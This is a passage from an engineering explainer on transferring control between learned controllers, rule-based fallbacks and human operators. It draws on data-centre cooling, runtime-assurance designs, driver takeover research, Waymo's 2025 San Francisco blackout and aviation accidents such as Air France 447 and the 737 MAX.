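If the learned controller regained control of the valves as soon as the room fell below 24.5°C and still had the same fault, it would warm the room again, and the loop would be back in charge within minutes. The owner therefore sets a separate condition for returning control, which requires that the room has stayed below 22.5°C for 30 minutes and that the cause of the handoff has cleared.

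Engineers call a gap between two such thresholds hysteresis. From 22.5°C, the room takes four minutes to reach the trigger even with the valves shut, so a brief disturbance is unlikely to cause another handoff. During the 30 minutes, the learned controller can also produce six settings in shadow mode, and the box can check whether any would have been dangerous.

A cool room is evidence that the loop works, but it provides little information about the learned controller. The owner therefore has to define "cleared" for each cause, and no measurement can show that an unknown cause has cleared. After a network fault, "cleared" might mean 30 minutes without a lost reading, and after a sensor fault, that the new thermometer agrees with a second one. If a heatwave and new servers caused the problem, cooler weather clears it only until the next hot day. The lasting remedy is to test or retrain the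 controller for hot weather with the new servers running.

A learned controller trained on a degraded system may perform worse just after a successful repair, because the system no longer behaves as it did during training. Luo and colleagues found that recalibrating a chiller's temperature sensors made the readings jump, and they note that cleaning a heat exchanger immediately makes a chiller more efficient.

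Returning control in stages limits the damage if the owner has misjudged. *LC-Opt* proposes introducing a new learned controller in stages: shadow mode first, then supervised control of a small, non-critical part of the plant, then broader control. The same order suits a controller coming back after a fault. In the hall, the controller could operate one of the four valves for a day while the loop operates the other three. If the controller shut its valve, the hall would lose about a quarter of its cooling, and the loop could open the other valves to compensate.

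Shadow mode let Ali and colleagues test the controller's advice in the hotels without disturbing guests. They found that the advice tracked room temperature in the right direction but swung between extremes for fan-coil units, a type on which the controller had not trained. However, shadow mode cannot show what a setting would have done, because the setting never reaches the valve. Ali and colleagues therefore claim only that such trials can establish fitness to take control, and leave any claim of better performance to a live pilot.

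### Repeated switching

Separate thresholds slow down repeated switching but can't stop it while the fault remains. Suppose the learned controller handles the new servers badly, the box wrongly treats the cause as cleared, and the room reaches the trigger ten minutes after every return of control. With a 30-minute wait each time, there could be 36 handoffs a day. At $50 each, they would cost $1,800 a day, while the learned controller could save at most $72. At the earlier failure rate of one in 1,000, about one handoff a month would also fail.

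An owner who watches only for temperature alarms may miss this, because the room's temperature would rise and fall between about 22 and 25°C, always within its limit, and the daily average might look normal. A chart would show a sawtooth, with the named controller changing at each tooth. Counting the handoffs per day is a simpler check, and the count is easy to compare with the usual rate of one a month.

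The box can also limit the number of returns. For example, after two returns in 24 hours, it could leave the loop in control until someone has investigated. Another option is to double the waiting time after each failed return, which suits faults that come and go, such as an unreliable network link.

Ali and colleagues built similar protections into the hotel system. The learned controller can become active after at least five hours in shadow mode if its predicted rate of violations is below 40%, or when an operator orders it. It loses control automatically if the measured rate reaches 60%. The system also holds valve commands for three cycles and ignores changes smaller than 2%. The violation thresholds look lax even for hotel rooms and would be useless for servers, but the principle that the test for getting control should be stricter than the test for keeping it applies to both.

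### Software or a person

Giving control back is usually not urgent, unlike taking it away. If the hall's loop keeps control of the valves for eight hours until the day shift arrives, the owner loses $24 in energy savings, less than half the cost of one false switch. This is a good reason to let software make the switch and have a person authorise the return.

The argument is weaker where the fallback can't do the job for long. Blood glucose rises if the artificial pancreas leaves the insulin pump off, and a rover that has braked to a stop makes no progress toward its destination. In such systems, waiting for a person may do more harm than returning control early. The same might be true of the hall if the loop could hold the temperature only by running both chillers at full capacity.

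Frequent requests would also lead the operator to approve returns out of habit. Software could reasonably return control on its own when the box has identified the cause, a measurement shows that the cause has cleared, and there has been no other handoff that day. A person should decide all other cases, and should see the reason for the handoff, what has changed since, and what the learned controller would have done in the meantime.

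### Neural Simplex and what followed

According to Phan and colleagues, early versions of the Simplex architecture kept the main controller disabled after it proposed an unrecoverable command, until someone re-enabled it by hand. Their design, Neural Simplex, returns control automatically and tries to correct the network that caused the handoff.

They proposed two tests for returning control to the network. The first simulates what would happen if the network took over from the current state, and returns control if no new handoff occurs within a set time, which was ten steps for the artificial pancreas. The second requires a minimum distance from the point of handoff. A simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second needed 0.2 metres to stop, had to stay 0.2 metres from obstacles, and was given another centimetre to allow for blind spots between sensors. When the rover was moving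 at full speed, the fallback therefore took over if the next step would bring an obstacle closer than 0.41 metres. The network regained control only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away. The rover could travel at most the extra 0.4 metres in five steps of a tenth of a second, so another handoff was impossible for the next four steps.

While the fallback drove, the network kept proposing commands in shadow mode. A simulator calculated where each command would have led one step later. A training program penalised commands that would have caused a handoff, rewarded useful ones and adjusted the network accordingly. Phan and colleagues tested the networks without a fallback before and after this retraining, using the same 1,000 starting points, and counted the runs in which a network proposed an unrecoverable command.

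| Simulated system | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Rover among obstacles | 100 | 8 |
| Artificial pancreas | 1,000 | 0 |
| Pendulum balanced on a cart | 976 | 0 |

The rover also reached its target more often, in 970 runs instead of 865. These improvements took about 71,000 retraining updates, whereas after three million more steps of ordinary training, 78 runs still had an unrecoverable command. Phan and colleagues attribute the difference to the retraining examples, which concentrated on situations close to a handoff.

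The rover result is the most informative because the researchers had deliberately undertrained the other two networks, which left a lot of room for improvement. But the rover's obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, and every test used a simulator that matched the simulated machine. If one of two pumps has failed and the simulator still models both as working, the network will learn to rely on cooling that no longer exists. Like any other new version, the retrained network also needs a trial alongside the old one.

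Phan and colleagues stress that the choice of test for returning control doesn't affect safety, because the fallback can always take over again. This is true in their model, where the fallback never fails, but not in a real plant, where it can.

Later designs differ mainly in how cautious they are about giving control back. In Black-Box Simplex, the main controller makes a new proposal at every step and regains control as soon as one passes the check. Slagel, White and colleagues use a separate return condition in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, and prove their rules for it with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. The engineer specifies when the main controller may run and when the fallback must stay in charge, and must prove, among other things, that the main controller may run whenever the fallback no longer has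 to stay in charge. The hall's thresholds meet this requirement, since a room below 22.5°C is always below 24.5°C.

The proof also allows for a monitor that checks only at intervals. In one example, two drones fly towards each other along a street, and the fallback moves one of them sideways. Suppose the drones must stay 50 metres apart and each flies at up to 10 metres per second. If the sideways acceleration is 4 metres per second squared, moving 50 metres sideways takes five seconds. A monitor that checks once a second can add another second, and the drones can close 120 metres in those six seconds, so the fallback must take over when they are 170 metres apart. Control returns once the other drone is more than 50 metres behind, so at a distance of 60 metres the fallback may be needed while the drones are approaching but not after they have passed each other.

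Slagel and colleagues also give a rule for proving that control can return to the main controller. It shows that at least one possible run of the fallback leads back to a state where the main controller may run. To guarantee a return, an owner would need to show that every run does.

### Cooling systems in service

Google's 2018 data-centre cooling system used a learned controller that could hand control back to rule-based software. Gamble and Gao explain that the 2016 version only recommended settings, which staff then applied. The staff found this took too much effort and asked for automatic control.

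In the 2018 system, a monitor continuously checked whether the learned controller was breaking a safety constraint. If it was, control switched automatically to what Gamble and Gao call a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to prevent sudden changes. Operators could override any AI action, and they wrote the list of constraints the learned controller had to respect. Google kept the controller within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings, and planned to widen the range later. The reported improvement still rose from 12% at launch to about 30% over nine months.

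Gamble and Gao don't say what the neutral state is, when control can return to the AI, or how many failovers occurred. They also don't make clear whether the smooth transfer started from the learned controller's last settings, which would be risky if those settings had caused the violation. An owner could copy the list of safeguards but would have to work out every threshold themselves.

The Trane trials provide better evidence that control of a plant can be switched routinely. Luo and colleagues had the building's control system modified for safe switching, and one of their methods was to alternate daily between the learned controller and the rules during each three-month trial. If they had alternated every day, each site would have had about 90 planned handoffs. They excluded the first two hours of data after each handoff so that the previous controller's effects wouldn't distort the comparison.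 An owner should allow a similar settling period before judging a controller that has just taken back control. But these handoffs were scheduled and the plant was working, which made them much easier than handoffs during a fault.

Public evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about performance. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site can achieve. It describes Google's 2016 result as still the best-known benchmark. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review, cites a finding that few studies show full-scale deployment in real buildings with commercial hardware.

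Companies have meanwhile moved to liquid-cooled AI servers, whose power can jump from idle to maximum within seconds. Phaidra (2026), which supplies a learned controller for them, says that conventional PID loops react three to five minutes late because they respond only once the coolant warms. Its controller reads the servers' power use directly. By the company's own figures, it responds in under ten seconds and, in tests at working data centres, reduced temperature overshoot by 75 to 80% compared with well-tuned PID loops.

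Phaidra adds that sites can then run their cooling water warmer, which saves energy but could leave a PID fallback without the margin it needs. Suppose a sudden load makes the temperature overshoot by 4°C under PID but only 1°C under the learned controller, so the owner runs the water 3°C warmer. If the learned controller fails just as a large job starts, the temperature will peak 3°C higher than it used to under PID, however smooth the transfer. The owner would have to limit the servers' power from the handoff until the water has cooled.

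## Handing control to people

The standby loop is already reading its thermometer when a handoff comes, but the operator may be away from the controls. Before a person can take control, an alarm has to reach them, and they have to stop what they are doing and work out what has failed. Their controls also have to work, and enough time must remain for their action to take effect.

Suppose the data hall's control box fails while the valves are shut. The table of degraded conditions assigns the valves to the operator. A separate alarm sounds after a minute. The operator takes one minute to notice it, two to find out what has failed, two to walk to the hall and two to open the four valves by hand. The cold water takes another two minutes to arrive. Ten minutes after the failure, a hall that started at 22°C is at 27°C. An operator who lacked practice with the valves, or was unsure which controller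 held them, would be too late. The owner could fit springs that open the valves whenever the box stops working. The operator would then take over a hall that is too cold, which is much less urgent.

### How long drivers take

Most measurements of takeover time come from research on conditionally automated cars, which drive themselves while the driver reads or watches a video but can issue a request to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these requests. It defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

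The most often quoted average takeover time is 2.72 seconds, from a 2019 meta-analysis in which Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies, mainly in driving simulators. The values they collected range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), which reuses the data, explains that each value is the mean for one test condition, so the range for individual drivers must be wider. In a 2017 experiment with non-urgent takeover requests, Eriksson and Stanton recorded times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026).

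Drivers of real cars can take over faster. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported. The drivers were probably test drivers who were already watching the road, so the figure is a poor guide to how quickly someone watching a film would take over.

The times below are from simulator experiments that the review summarises.

| Drivers and situation | Mean takeover time | Standard deviation |
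|---|---|---|
| Younger, no other task, light traffic, urgent | 2.6 s | 1.0 s |
| Younger, no other task, heavy traffic, urgent | 3.5 s | 1.2 s |
| Younger, on the phone, heavy traffic, urgent | 3.7 s | 1.2 s |
| Younger, reading, light traffic, not urgent | 3.6 s | 1.8 s |
| Older, reading, light traffic, not urgent | 4.3 s | 1.8 s |

A handover has to allow more than the average time, because some drivers take far longer. If the older readers' times, which average 4.3 seconds, follow a lognormal curve (a common shape for data with a long tail of high values), about one driver in 20 would need more than 7.8 seconds and one in 80 more than 10 seconds.

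### From first input to regained control

A driver can take the wheel without knowing what is in the next lane, so reacting and regaining control are separate stages of a takeover. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* measured both stages with 30 people in a simulator. They took 3.12 seconds on average to react, with a standard deviation of 0.62 seconds. The gap to the car in front and that car's acceleration had no significant effect on reaction time, but both significantly affected how long drivers then needed to regain control. A test that records only the driver's first input could therefore miss the difference between a hard takeover and an easy one.

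The amount of warning also affects the two stages differently. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes an experiment in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven. In another experiment, drivers reacted best overall with six seconds' warning, and in a third, drivers understood their surroundings best with 16 to 30 seconds.

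Some cars give drivers far less time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real vehicles in situations where their steering systems reached their limits. The cars issued a takeover request only about half a second before leaving the lane. According to the study, 2.72 seconds is generally considered the minimum a driver needs to regain control safely. That minimum is too low, because 2.72 seconds is an average time to a driver's first input. Many drivers take longer to make that input, and longer still to regain control.

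### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

Under UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane-keeping systems, a car must begin a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. This normally means slowing to a stop. The car must wait at least ten seconds after the request started, except after a severe failure, when it may begin at once. At 100 km/h a car travels 278 metres in ten seconds, and the automated system has to keep driving safely throughout that time.

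Ten seconds is long enough for most of the first driver inputs that researchers have measured, and longer than the six or seven seconds that produced the best reactions. But drivers understood the road best when they had 16 to 30 seconds, and some of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers would have missed a ten-second deadline. The rule is reasonable only because the car can stop itself if the driver is too slow.

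Liang and colleagues found that drivers given more warning before a takeover tend to respond later, and that beyond some point the extra time adds little safety. Drivers may also take a very early request for a false alarm. The review proposes predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer, so that a driver who is reading would get more warning than one who is watching the road. This looks sensible, but the prediction would be least reliable for the unusually slow drivers who need it most.

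### Advice from a distance

The person who helps a driverless taxi is usually in an office. With remote driving, that person steers and brakes over a network link. With remote advice, the person answers a question or suggests a path, and the software goes on driving.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published letters in which several companies describe their arrangements for remote assistance. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, writes that its agents only advise, and that the software can reject their suggestions. The agents don't watch the cars continuously. They answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, and the software usually resolves the problem before they reply. Tesla also lets staff drive a car remotely as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but says it has used this only in training.

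Remote driving is more sensitive than remote advice to delays on the link, because when a person only advises, the software still brakes and avoids collisions. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds from the company's US centres and 250 from those abroad. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report critical of the industry from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 30 mph travels four metres in that time.

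But advice can determine what a car does. The same report describes a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. An agent who never steers also controls when a car moves if the car waits for the agent's answer. To judge how much a system depends on remote staff, an engineer therefore has to know what it does when it gets no reply.

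### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars had a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but in some cases the software sent a request to a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed.

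Waymo (2026) described the events in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services. Some traffic signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation began to far exceed the usual volume, and agents took longer to answer. Some cars waited for answers at junctions where the signals were out. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

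Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of needing outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car then drove on by itself. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops with other causes, such as traffic jams, and that some of the cars may not have needed help.

A car that eventually drove on could have blocked a junction for a long time. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo declined to disclose at a city hearing in March 2026 how long the stopped cars had obstructed traffic. SFCTA counts at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car. It also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, which involved at most 829 cars.

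*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. One staff member was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transit vehicle by 41.

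In January a Waymo representative told the commission that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports. Waymo said in its filing that it knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city documented at least four such incidents. The city thinks its records undercount these incidents because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. It also concedes that it can't easily separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

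SFMTA says that dispatchers had already had trouble with the same hotline during an emergency in June 2025, when they called it five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

#### The critics and Waymo's changes

Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The Cyprus Mail reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures.

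In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith questions whether a car is fully driverless if it pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for help where a human driver wouldn't. He says it arguably belongs in the same category as cars that need a driver ready to take over. He also suspects that the industry has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests for help when there are too many. Some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking one another, so staff would have needed to free them in the right order.

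Waymo replied that it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was small, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. It has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. Staff can now also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they send fewer requests. At the March hearing, Waymo apologised and said it had given its hotline staff more training. The changes address the right weakness, but only another large power cut or a realistic rehearsal would show whether they are enough.

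#### What regulators did

Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for new rules to address. The city disagreed, and SFMTA asked for mandatory emergency plans that scale with fleet size, exercises to test them, and disclosure of where cars stop and for how long. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which also issues permits, said soon after the power cut that it was drafting rules on how responsive remote drivers must be.

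In March 2026, Senator Markey asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate remote assistance for autonomous vehicles, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). His report found that no federal standards governed remote assistance and that all seven companies he had questioned refused to disclose how often staff intervene. His office also said he planned a bill on the location and qualifications of remote staff, communication delays and reporting.

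The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways in November 2026 because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

### Why the requests arrive together

One agent can serve many cars on an ordinary day because the cars need help at different times. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty worldwide for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent spends 30 seconds on each request and that each car requests help once every half hour, independently of the others. The 70 agents could then handle 140 requests a minute, while an average of 100 would arrive. More than 140 would arrive in fewer than one minute in 10,000.

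During a power cut, hundreds of cars send agents the same request at once. If 800 cars each make one extra request every eight minutes, the total rises from 100 to 200 a minute and the queue grows by 60 a minute. Within five minutes, a new request has to wait more than two minutes, long enough for the commission to count the stop in its statistics. After 20 minutes, 1,200 requests are waiting, and a new one takes nearly nine minutes to reach an agent. Even if demand then drops back to 100 a minute, the agents need another half hour to clear the queue.

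Blocked roads can make the queue grow faster. Suppose every ten requests hold up traffic enough to cause three more, which cause further requests in the same proportion. The rate then rises from 200 requests a minute to about 286. After 20 minutes, about 2,900 requests are waiting, and a new one waits about 21 minutes for an agent.

This arithmetic shows how a backlog can form, but not what happened in San Francisco. The cars met 7,000 dark signals, which is about 11 a minute over the 11 hours from noon, and fewer than 60 a minute even if they met them all within two hours. Seventy agents taking 30 seconds per request should have managed that unless they were already busy. So either the answers took much longer, other kinds of request also surged, or few of the agents were available for this task. Waymo assigns each request only to an agent trained for it, and keeps its request volumes and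 staffing ratio confidential.

To keep up with 200 requests a minute, the company would need 100 agents, 30 of whom would have little to do on most days. Answering the shared question once would require fewer agents. If dark signals cause all the extra requests, marking the area as blacked out brings demand back to 100 requests a minute. But that one decision affects hundreds of cars, so a mistake matters far more than a mistake about one junction.

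The failure that causes cars to request help may also make it harder for agents to respond, and adding agents doesn't help if they can't reach the car. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights, and Waymo's filing mentions outages at its facilities from about 3 pm.

Cooling plants have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose one operator looks after ten data halls, and a heatwave makes a chiller fail in three of them at once. As before, each hall's backup program starts shedding work 15 minutes after the failure. If the operator needs ten minutes per hall to choose which work to move, they will have finished the first hall, be halfway through the second and not have started the third when the programs start. An owner who plans for each hall separately would have put the operator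 in charge of server load in all three.

### If nobody answers

Every request to a person needs a deadline and a prepared action for when it passes. According to Waymo's letter, a car that loses contact with its remote staff can drive on and find a place to pull over. But a rule that applies only when the connection fails won't move a car that is waiting for a busy agent. On 20 December many cars could presumably still reach the queue, and according to the company's filing they were designed to wait until an agent dealt with their request.

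The car should request help before it reaches the junction, because its fallback options are worse once it has stopped there. At 25 mph, a request 150 metres before the junction gives an agent about 13 seconds to answer. If the agent doesn't answer, the car can treat the signal as a four-way stop, provided its sensors have a clear view of the other traffic. Otherwise it can park at the kerb before the junction.

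Parking is a good default for one car but not necessarily for several hundred, which could fill the kerbs that fire engines and buses need, so the operating company also needs a limit for the whole fleet. Zoox, another robotaxi company, writes in its letter to Senator Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer taxis available if necessary. A company could also stop sending cars into an area when the wait for an agent passes 30 seconds. Like the data hall's trigger temperature, this limit has to leave time for the remedy to work. Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after requests surged, and the cars still had to get off the streets.

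If neither the car nor the company acts in time, people at the scene have to step in. According to SFMTA, firefighters blocked by a robotaxi try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If remote staff can't move the car, the company may release it to the firefighters, who drive it away. At the March hearing, city officials and Waymo agreed that the companies rely too heavily on first responders for this.

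## Recognising the limits of each approach during operation

Before deciding whether to take over the data hall's valves, an operator has to work out from the readings what has gone wrong. An operator who knows how each kind of controller tends to fail may notice a fault that the monitors did not detect, and is less likely to take control away from the wrong controller.

Engineers commonly expect rule-based software to fail at a threshold and in the same way each time, and to apply a correct rule to a false reading. They expect a learned component to give plausible output in unfamiliar conditions, to drift over months, and to change after an update. These are good first guesses, but all have exceptions.

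| What the operator sees | Rule-based software | Learned component | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour changes suddenly | Common, because a reading has crossed a limit | Less common, because a network has few fixed limits to cross | A loop with a drifting thermometer goes wrong gradually, and the Trane controller gave up control at once when it had no safe action |
| The fault repeats in the same conditions | Usually | Usually, until someone retrains the network | Stored values, or two computers that take turns, can make a rule-based fault come and go |
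| Commands look normal but the room is too warm | A sensor may be wrong | Conditions may be unfamiliar, or a sensor may be wrong | A failed pump looks the same with either controller |
| Performance declines over months | The tuning no longer suits the plant | The training records no longer resemble the plant | Worn equipment causes the same decline |
| Behaviour changes after an update | Engineers can usually list the rules they changed | Retraining can change the response to any condition | A change to a single number in a rule can be dangerous |

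Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that models can get worse over time. "Drift" is a slightly misleading word for this, because a network with fixed weights still gives the same answers to the same inputs. Usually the plant has changed. If the owner replaces a third of the servers, the learned controller's forecasts may get worse although nobody has touched it, and the feedback loop's tuning may suit the hall less well too. The operator therefore can't tell from a gradual decline which kind of controller is at fault.

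### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic with 228 people on board. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs what the software did and what the pilots could see.

At 2:10:05 the aircraft's measured airspeeds became inconsistent, probably because ice crystals had blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure speed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The computers detected this and rejected the measurements. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls changed from "normal law", in which the software protects the aircraft against flying too slowly or too fast, to "alternate law", without those protections. The two co-pilots were now flying by hand near the aircraft's ceiling while the captain rested.

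The pilot at the controls raised the nose. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, lost speed and left its flight envelope within a minute. It then stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The stall lasted until the aircraft hit the sea, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

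The handoff followed a sensible rule, since an autopilot shouldn't fly on inconsistent airspeed readings. The screens showed the crew that the autopilot was off and the control law had changed, but not that the computers had rejected the airspeeds. Many other messages followed, replacing one another quickly as the software reordered them by priority. The co-pilots realised that they had lost speed information but never connected this with the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

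The stall warning relied on readings of the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the software treated these readings as invalid and the warning stopped. The speed was often below that limit during the stall, so the warning stopped while the angle was around 40 degrees. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he then raised the nose and the warning stopped.

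A programmer could easily write the same fault into the data hall's software. A rule that discards temperatures above 35°C as sensor errors would also silence the high-temperature alarm at 35.1°C. The operator can guard against this by asking whether an alarm stopped because the danger had passed or because the software had lost the reading.

The flight director probably made matters worse. It draws two bars on the pilot's main display to show where to point the nose. The bars vanished when the speeds became inconsistent and came back several times without any action by the crew, whereas the autopilot would stay off until someone switched it on. BEA thinks the bars became more credible when they reappeared, since a pilot would assume that guidance on the screen was valid. At one stage they could have prompted the pilot to hold the nose about 12.5 degrees up in a stalled aircraft. The unreliable-airspeed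 procedure required crews to switch the flight director off, but this crew never began the procedure.

Nobody can know what the pilot was following, and BEA words this part cautiously. It also considers the crew's training and teamwork important. But the investigators found that crews in earlier airspeed failures had also often dismissed the stall warning as false, which makes it hard to attribute the accident to three unusual pilots.

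### The Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike the Airbus software, which detected bad readings and gave up control, the software in the Boeing 737 MAX kept acting on a bad reading. Lion Air flight 610, a 737 MAX, crashed soon after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, traces how one sensor started the sequence of events.

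The aircraft had an automatic function called MCAS, which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It was meant for manual flight at a high angle of attack with the flaps up. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, and on this flight that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS worked as designed but responded to a false angle.

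After the crew raised the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for a few seconds at a time. The captain corrected it each time with the electric trim switch, and after a pause of at least five seconds MCAS could act again. By the investigators' timeline, MCAS did so 21 times in just over five minutes. The captain then asked the first officer to take over. The first officer trimmed too little after each push, and in less than a minute the trim fell from 5.4 units to 0.3. By then he was pulling on the control column with more than 90 pounds of force, and the aircraft was descending at over 10,000 feet a minute.

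This was a bad moment for a handoff because the captain had been holding the aircraft roughly level by constant correction, which may have hidden how serious the fault was. When a person or controller has been working hard to keep a plant steady, the handoff should include how much correction that took.

#### Why the signs did not lead to the fault

From take-off onwards, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the crew saw alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. But the nose was fairly level and the speed was high, which contradicted the stall warning. The crew received no alert about the angle-of-attack sensors. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to display an alert when the two sensors disagreed, but the software displayed it only on aircraft with an optional indicator that Lion Air hadn't chosen.

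The fault also didn't look like the one in the checklist. The only procedure that led pilots to switch off the electric trim was for a "runaway stabiliser", which moves continuously. MCAS stopped, so the pilots could correct the trim, and then started again. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupted an automatic nose-down movement, but Boeing had designed MCAS to bypass that feature. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the agreement of the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

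Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise such a failure and respond correctly, an assumption KNKT judged wrong. After a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) issued *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, which urged the FAA to act. According to Aerospace America, the report found that multiple alerts can add to pilots' workload, and that the combination of alerts in these accidents did not prompt the crews to carry out the right procedure immediately.

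#### The flight before

On the previous flight, another crew had flown the same aircraft to Jakarta with the same fault and landed safely. The captain compared the instruments and found that his were faulty. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit pointed out that the aircraft was diving. After 12 activations of MCAS, or about three minutes and 40 seconds, the crew cut off the electric trim. The captain later switched it back on, the nose dropped again, and he switched it off for the rest of the flight. Switching the trim back on was a good test of the diagnosis because he changed one thing and the symptom returned, but it was reasonable only because the crew had enough height to recover.

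The captain's written report listed only the airspeed and altitude messages and a pressure warning light. It left out the column shaker, the trim movement and the switches that had stopped it. Someone returned those switches to normal after landing. The maintenance engineer read the report and checked the aircraft's onboard maintenance system but didn't find the sensor fault, and the next crew took off without discussing the earlier problems.

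The 737 MAX is also an exception to two of the generalisations about rule-based software. Its two flight control computers alternated between flights in running MCAS, and each read the sensor on its own side. A faulty left sensor could therefore trigger MCAS on one flight and not on the next, unless the crew had powered the aircraft down in between. An engineer seeing this intermittent fault might wrongly suspect a cause other than a fixed rule. During development, Boeing had also raised the maximum stabiliser movement per MCAS activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees without updating all the safety documents, so an operator should also ask what changed in the conventional software.

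### A silent failure under investigation

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) uses neural networks to interpret camera images while a human driver supervises. A separate function should detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded the images and warn the driver. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, began investigating failures of this function in October 2024. In March 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA lists nine crashes, including one that killed someone and another that injured someone.

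In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact, according to a passage quoted in CleanTechnica (2026). Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* adds that the software had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. A later update to the detection function would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

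This looks like a silent failure in two layers, because both the cameras' view and the check on that view got worse. The car kept steering, and the driver got no warning. But NHTSA is still investigating whether there is a defect and hasn't announced that it found one. The nine crashes also don't show how often the alerts worked, because the file doesn't include drives that ended safely. Nor do they show whether the fault lay in a neural network or in conventional code that judges the images.

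The alert itself is also under scrutiny. In 2024 Tesla changed it from red to yellow and removed its sound, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese outlet's summary of a report by the car site Electrek. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers are more likely to miss a real warning. In this case drivers can at least judge the conditions for themselves, since a driver squinting into low sun can suspect that the cameras are impaired too, whatever the screen shows.

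### When one controller hides another's fault

The signs get harder to read when two controllers share a plant, because one can cover for the other.

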